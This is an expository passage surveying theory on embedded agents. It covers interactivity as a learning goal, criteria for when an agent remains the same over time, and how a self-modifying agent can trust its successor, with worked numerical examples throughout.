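However, embedding shows only that an agent's capacity is finite. Squares of 100 cells and 100 billion cells both satisfy the definition, so a designer choosing between them still needs a number like c.

The definition also ties the agent to a fixed set of cells. A glider, the best-known moving pattern in Life, shifts one cell diagonally every four steps and soon leaves any such set behind. In Orseau and Ring's model the heart may drift away from its original cells, because the utility function can follow it. (The next section discusses what makes it the same agent.)

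### Complex but predictable behaviour

Lewandowski and colleagues propose a goal for such an agent, which they call interactivity. Let the agent's behaviour b be the sequence of its inputs and outputs, and let K be algorithmic complexity, with the world itself as the reference computer. For the next T steps,

interactivity = K(future b) − K(future b | past b).

The second term is the length of the shortest program that outputs the future behaviour when it is given the past behaviour. Interactivity is therefore the number of bits that the past saves in describing the future. These are approximate values for three robots that each produce one bit per step for the next million steps:

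| Behaviour | Complexity | Complexity given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| New coin tosses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Almost 0 |
| Repeats an old list of a million coin tosses | 1,000,000 | Almost 0 | 1,000,000 |

A robot that always does the same thing scores low because there is nothing complicated to predict, and one that acts randomly also scores low because its past doesn't help predict what it will do.

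Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that interactivity measures "a capability for continually adaptive behaviour", though they call this thesis speculative. The third robot is a counterexample, because it scores a million bits while playing a recording in a loop, regardless of what happens around it. High interactivity shows that the past and the future have a lot in common, which may be because the agent learned something or because it repeats itself.

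### Capacity and never ceasing to learn

Two theorems connect interactivity with the big world hypothesis. In the first, C is the agent's capacity, which the size of its internal state limits. For some fraction α and a constant that doesn't depend on the agent,

αC − constant < highest possible interactivity ≤ C + constant.

The upper limit rests on the claim that an agent can't generate behaviour more complex than itself. For the lower limit, Lewandowski and colleagues describe an agent that uses part of its memory to store its history and the rest to simulate a smaller agent. It goes through every possible future of T steps and picks the next output that leads to the highest interactivity. More memory therefore allows more interactivity. Capacity here doesn't include time, so it ignores how long this search takes. With one bit of output per step, looking 100 steps ahead would require checking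 about 10³⁰ futures.

The argument for the upper limit has a gap, because behaviour includes inputs, which the agent doesn't generate. Suppose a loudspeaker plays the same million random bits over and over to a robot that does nothing. The robot's inputs alone give it an interactivity of about a million bits, even though it has hardly any memory. The constant could be large enough to cover everything complicated in the robot's surroundings, but then we would learn little about the robot from the limit. The argument works best for an agent that produces all its own inputs.

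The second theorem concerns a computable version of interactivity, which measures how much learning improves the agent's predictions. Its two parts match the conditions Kumar and colleagues set for a big world: the agent's finite capacity limits its score, and an agent that stops learning scores less than it could. The proof of the second part is short. If the predictor stops learning, the improvement is zero by definition. If the agent's policy stops changing, its behaviour follows a fixed pattern, which the predictor could eventually learn completely, leaving nothing to improve.

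So an agent has to keep learning if its goal is interactivity. The theorem doesn't imply the same for other goals. For example, a robot that has learned every street in an unchanging town can stop learning and still deliver every parcel on time.

### Prediction errors in place of shortest programs

Because K is uncomputable, Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with prediction error. They use two copies of a predictor that forecasts the agent's coming behaviour. One copy stays frozen and the other keeps learning as the behaviour unfolds. The score is

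Σ (frozen copy's error)² − Σ (learning copy's error)².

Suppose the behaviour is a single number per step. Both copies start by predicting 0, and the learning copy always predicts the last number it saw. Over three steps the scores are:

| Behaviour | Frozen copy | Learning copy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 11 |
| 1 or −1 at random | 3 | 5 on average | −2 on average |

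(The predictor in the experiment is more elaborate. It forecasts a weighted sum of all future behaviour and corrects itself by a small amount at each step.)

This score measures something different from exact interactivity, so it is not just an approximation of it. Exact interactivity compares knowing the whole past with knowing nothing. The frozen copy already contains what the predictor has learned so far, so the new score counts only what the predictor learns in the next few steps. For the robot with the recording, once the predictor has memorized the recording, both copies predict it perfectly and the score is zero, while exact interactivity stays at a million bits. The computable version is therefore closer to the idea of continual adaptation than the definition it replaces.

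### An agent that observes only itself

In the experiment, the agent has no outside world. Its only input is its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and from this its policy network produces the next one. At each step the program

1. uses the policy to generate the next ten actions,
2. computes the score for those actions with a frozen and a learning copy of the predictor,
3. adjusts the policy to raise the score, and
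4. takes one action and lets the real predictor learn from it.

The policy is rewarded for actions that the predictor can't yet forecast but can quickly learn to forecast. The predictor is always linear, meaning it only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results.

Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of policy network. A deep linear network has several layers, each linear like the predictor. A ReLU network also sets negative numbers to zero between layers, which lets it compute many more functions. The linear network sustained its interactivity, and its actions formed a slowly changing wave that a fixed linear function could predict only for a short time. The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure.

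Wider linear networks did slightly better, and deeper ones did much better. The benefit of depth is surprising because several linear layers in a row can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't. Lewandowski and colleagues explain that the additional layers let the network change its function faster.

The comparison doesn't show that linear networks are better at continual learning in general. The networks had at most four layers, but adjusting the policy meant tracing effects back through ten actions, which is like training a network 40 layers deep. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting instability may partly explain why the ReLU networks failed. A linear predictor may also suit a linear policy.

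The paper describes the lack of an outside world as an advantage, because the task becomes harder as the agent improves and nobody has to design it. But the experiment therefore provides no evidence about agents that have to cope with events they didn't cause. To use interactivity in an ordinary environment, an agent would have to learn a model of that environment or estimate interactivity in some other way, which the paper leaves to future work.

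Lewandowski and colleagues suggest adding interactivity to an agent's ordinary reward to encourage exploration. *Artificial Agency Program* similarly rewards an agent for improving its predictions of what it observes, but subtracts penalties for moving and computing. Without such penalties or some other goal, a delivery robot could score well by driving in slowly changing loops around an empty car park. The changing wave that the agent produced in the experiment likewise serves no purpose beyond raising its score.

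## What makes it the same agent over time

Suppose a delivery robot uses 10 million operations to build its table of distances, and the owner replaces its program after 60 rounds. The new program keeps the table and uses it for another 60 rounds. As before, finding distances takes 120,000 operations per round without the table and 20,000 with it.

If this is one agent throughout, it has used 12.4 million operations over 120 rounds, or about 103,000 per round, and building the table has saved it a net 2 million. If the new program is a new agent, the first agent used about 187,000 operations per round, and building the table took 4 million more operations than it saved that agent. The second agent used only 20,000 per round because it inherited the table. The computer performed the same operations either way, so the average number of operations per round over an agent's lifetime is undefined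 until someone decides when that lifetime begins and ends.

### Four criteria

The simplest criterion is that an agent lasts as long as its program does. This suits bounded optimality, which scores programs. But every update to the program would then end the agent. Orseau and Ring's agent, which can choose a new program at every step, might last only one step. Two robots that run the same program would also count as one agent, even if they have learned different things.

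A second criterion identifies the agent with a region of space, such as the inside of the robot's casing. By this criterion, the robot remains the same agent after the swap. But it would also remain the same agent if the owner erased everything and installed a chess program, and a glider in the Game of Life would stop being the same agent as soon as it left its original cells.

Under a third criterion, an agent continues as long as its stored state does. The robot continues because its notes survive, but if the owner copied the notes to another robot, there would be two continuations.

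Under the last criterion, continuity of organisation, an agent remains the same agent as long as its parts keep doing the same jobs for each other, even if every part is eventually replaced, as in a company with staff turnover. The robot meets this criterion if the new program can read the old notes, update them and use them to plan routes. If the program can't read them, the robot is no longer the same agent, even though the notes still exist.

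Whether the robot is still the same agent after each of three events depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | Program swapped, notes kept | Notes erased, program kept | Both moved to a new computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same program | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same region | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stored state | Yes | No | Yes |
| Organisation | If the new program can use the notes | If the program can rebuild them | Yes |

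### Lineages and copies

*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) precisely defines continuity of content for cellular automata and similar deterministic systems. A lineage is a sequence of regions, one per time step. Each step's score is the number of bits needed to describe the new content given the old, or the old given the new, whichever is larger. The lineage's score is the highest score among its steps.

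This definition, applied loosely to the robot, distinguishes gradual from sudden replacement. If the owner installs an unrelated program of 8 million bits in one step, specifying that change takes about 8 million bits. If the owner changes 80 bits at a time, specifying each change takes roughly 100 bits, including its position. With a threshold of 1,000 bits per step, only the gradual replacement preserves the lineage, although both end with the same program. The notes on their own form a lineage even through the sudden replacement, because each change to them takes few bits to specify. Whether the lineage continues therefore also depends on which region one follows.

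Doubrovinski also requires that most changes to the earlier region leave a trace in the later one that shows what the change was. It isn't enough for the later region to be easy to describe from the earlier one, because the same is true of two empty patches of a grid. In the robot's case, one could alter a note today and check whether next month's notes differ.

This test also distinguishes exact copies, which comparing their contents cannot do. If the owner copies the notes to a second robot, a later change to one robot's notes doesn't affect the other's, so one individual has split into two. Doubrovinski treats the ship of Theseus the same way. If someone replaces a ship's planks one by one and builds a second ship from the old ones, the original has split, and on this account there is no further fact about which ship is the original.

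Computation is harder to attribute when one agent splits into several. If ten robots inherit a table that took 10 million operations to build, counting the full amount for each robot gives a total of 100 million. Counting it only for the first makes the table look as if it required no computation for the other nine. Adding up the work done by the original agent and all its descendants avoids both problems, but doesn't give an operation count for any single robot.

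### Information carried into the future

The criteria so far start from a candidate agent. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) aims to find individuals without first assuming that they are cells, organisms or anything else with a visible boundary. It defines an individual as a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future.

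Divide the world into a system and its environment, with states Sₙ and Eₙ at time n. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, and I(X; Y | Z) is the same quantity for someone who already knows Z. The information that the present gives about the system's next state can be divided in two ways:

I(Sₙ, Eₙ; Sₙ₊₁) = I(Sₙ; Sₙ₊₁) + I(Eₙ; Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ)

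I(Sₙ, Eₙ; Sₙ₊₁) = I(Eₙ; Sₙ₊₁) + I(Sₙ; Sₙ₊₁ | Eₙ)

The first line credits the system with everything its own state predicts and leaves the rest to the environment. The second credits the environment first. Krakauer and colleagues use three of these terms to measure three kinds of individuality:

- **Organismal**, I(Sₙ; Sₙ₊₁): the system's state predicts its own future. A well-adapted organism scores high because it carries information about its surroundings as well as private information.
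- **Colonial**, I(Sₙ; Sₙ₊₁ | Eₙ): the system adds something that the environment doesn't already reveal. Krakauer and colleagues have in mind microbes that regulate themselves through constant interaction with their surroundings.
- **Environmentally determined**, I(Eₙ; Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ): the environment shapes the system, as a temperature gradient maintains a vortex in a fluid.

The difference between them is easiest to see when the system and the environment each hold one bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the first three cases below, the two bits are independent.

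| What the system does | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies the environment's bit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flips its bit if the environment's is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps its bit, which the environment always shares | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Krakauer and colleagues divide the information into four corresponding parts: unique to the system, unique to the environment, available only from both together, and shared by both. Theorists still disagree on how to calculate them in general.

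Under this measure, surviving the program swap is a matter of degree. In one example, many robots each have 900 random bits of notes and 100 random bits of program, and their owners replace the programs with unrelated ones from the owners' computers. Across the swap, the whole robot has 900 bits of organismal individuality and 100 bits of environmental determination. The program alone has 0 bits of individuality and 100 bits of environmental determination.

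Finding the boundary between an agent and its environment is harder. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* counts 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment, which is over a million for n = 20. Krakauer and colleagues also show that the organismal and colonial measures never fall when the system grows, so no part of the world can score higher than the whole. They suggest adding a penalty for size but don't specify one. The choice of time scale also matters, because almost everything persists for a millisecond but very little lasts a century.

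The measure also compares the same variables from one moment to the next. Doubrovinski concludes from this, in a comparison labeled provisional, that the measure can't handle complete turnover. For example, if the robot's notes move to a new computer, the variables that described the old computer no longer track the notes.

A hard disk in a drawer would score very well on Krakauer and colleagues' measure, since its present contents perfectly predict its future contents. They acknowledge that a full account of living individuals must also include the error-correcting mechanisms that preserve them. These mechanisms take work, which the measure doesn't count.

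### The work of keeping a capability

Sunehag does count this work, but asks whether a capability persists rather than whether an agent does. A capability persists under a class of disturbances if, however many occur, the system can still do the task after each one within a fixed work budget that includes any repairs it needs.

Suppose a team keeps a code word of k bits both in shared storage and in the current member's memory. Giving the word takes k + c units of work, where c is a small constant, and restoring a missing copy takes another k. With k = 1,000 and c = 10, an ordinary request takes 1,010 units, but the first request after someone leaves takes 2,010. A budget of 1,500 units per request is therefore enough only until the first departure. With 2,010 units per request, the team can replace its members indefinitely and still know the word.

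This guarantee assumes that the team loses at most one copy between requests, since nobody can restore the word if both are gone. The figures also apply only to this procedure. A team that never restores the member's copy needs only 1,010 units and keeps the word through any number of departures, but it loses the word permanently if the shared copy then disappears.

The speed of turnover can matter as much as the amount. In the depot with 20 workers and 20 roles, replacing k workers at once can require k(k − 1)/2 new trials to find out who suits which role. Replacing all 20 at once can therefore take 190 trials, while replacing them one at a time takes none, because each newcomer has only one role to fill. Sunehag assumes that the newcomers exactly fit the vacant roles and that the depot still has a record of the other assignments. The measure of work includes only the trials, not hiring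 or training.

Letting something fail and then repairing it can also take less computation than protecting it. If the robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing its table each round, and rebuilding it takes 10 million operations, then rebuilding takes an average of 10,000 operations per round. Protecting the table is worthwhile only if it takes fewer operations than that, all else being equal. Under the stored-state criterion, however, losing all its notes would end the agent, so the operations spent rebuilding them would count toward making a new one.

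### Replacing a part that others rely on

A new program may have to do more than the old program's main job. Suppose other software at the depot relies on the robot's program for T yes-or-no answers, such as whether a truck fits down a particular street. Sunehag proves that switching to a program that gives these answers can take work proportional to T, even when keeping the old program or switching to one that doesn't give them takes a constant amount of work.

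The result assumes that later tasks need all T answers, that no description of the answers is much shorter than the full list, and that the new program can't read the old program's list. The new program must then contain about T bits of answers, which take about T steps to write. Copying the old list into the new program achieves this. If the new program can still read the original list, a small adapter of fixed size is enough. The delivery robot's swap took little computation because its new program could read the old table.

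In Sunehag's construction, the two programs are equally hard to adopt at the start. The difficulty of switching later comes entirely from what has happened since, so comparing the two designs in isolation would not reveal it.

A second theorem shows that a short rule for generating a long list of answers can't always replace the list when each answer is needed quickly. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no questions and the program starts from the same saved state for each. Only 1,023 possible saved states are shorter than 10 bits, and each produces at most one list of answers within the time limit. There are 1,048,576 possible lists, so some list comes from none of these states. A short program can find the first such list by checking every possibility, but this takes far too long to meet the time limit. For T questions, the same argument shows that a replacement may need at least T/2 bits, rounded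 down, even though a short rule for the answers exists.

### The assumption of one unchanging policy

In the usual agent model, the environment changes but the agent follows one fixed policy, so the model can't represent a change in the agent's program. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the best fixed policy. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do, similarly assumes that their goals stay fixed. It can therefore infer the wrong goals for a child, whose goals change with age. Simply allowing the goals to change at every step wouldn't help, because almost any behaviour would then fit some sequence of goals.

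The assumption can also mislead an agent about itself. Someone who puts off a tax return because tomorrow is as good as today may not notice that each delay makes the next one more likely. Engineers who see an AI system as a fixed policy may believe they must solve every problem before switching it on, and neglect designs that people could keep correcting.

This criticism is weaker for agents that only learn, because a fixed policy (a function from histories to actions) can still describe them. A fixed policy no longer describes the agent when something outside the history changes it, as when its owner installs new software. A theorist can extend the model to allow such changes, but theorems proved for fixed policies then need new proofs.

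### Trusting a successor

An agent that can change its own program has to decide whether to trust the result. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this is the same problem as building a separate successor, because an embedded agent's future self is another part of its environment. The agent can't check a more capable successor by predicting its every choice, since that would require being equally capable already, so it has to trust the successor's judgement in general.

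Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove, and its successor uses the same rules of proof. The agent would like to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, which also explains the five-dollar example in the first section, an agent that could prove this could prove every statement, including "0 = 1". A consistent agent therefore can't prove that its own reasoning, or its successor's, is always right.

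*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act on them. This makes the problem manageable, but the first agent can no longer delegate any actions.

An agent that trusts its successor without a reason can put off a task forever. For example, if it must press a button once, on any day it likes, it can decide each morning that its future self will do it, and so never press it. Demski and Garrabrant call this the procrastination paradox. They report that the results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome rather than the best one.

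More recent proposals offer weaker assurances. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust over a limited period. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) builds on the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. It replaces the proof with statistical evidence and limits the risk of error across the whole series of changes. For example, if each of 100 changes has at most a 0.05% risk of being a mistake, the risk of making any mistake is at most 5%. Stricter limits require more testing and cause more improvements to be missed.

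The range of possible successors matters too. According to *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), a self-modifying agent keeps the usual guarantee that enough data will make a learner accurate, whatever the data's distribution, only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity of the predictors it could adopt. Without such a limit, the agent may fit its past data ever more closely without predicting new data any better.

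One successful change to an agent is weak evidence that later changes will succeed. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) constructs two systems with the same language model, starting agent, tests and first successor. In both, the first update passes its tests and improves performance. One system can then improve further, but no later update changes the other's performance.
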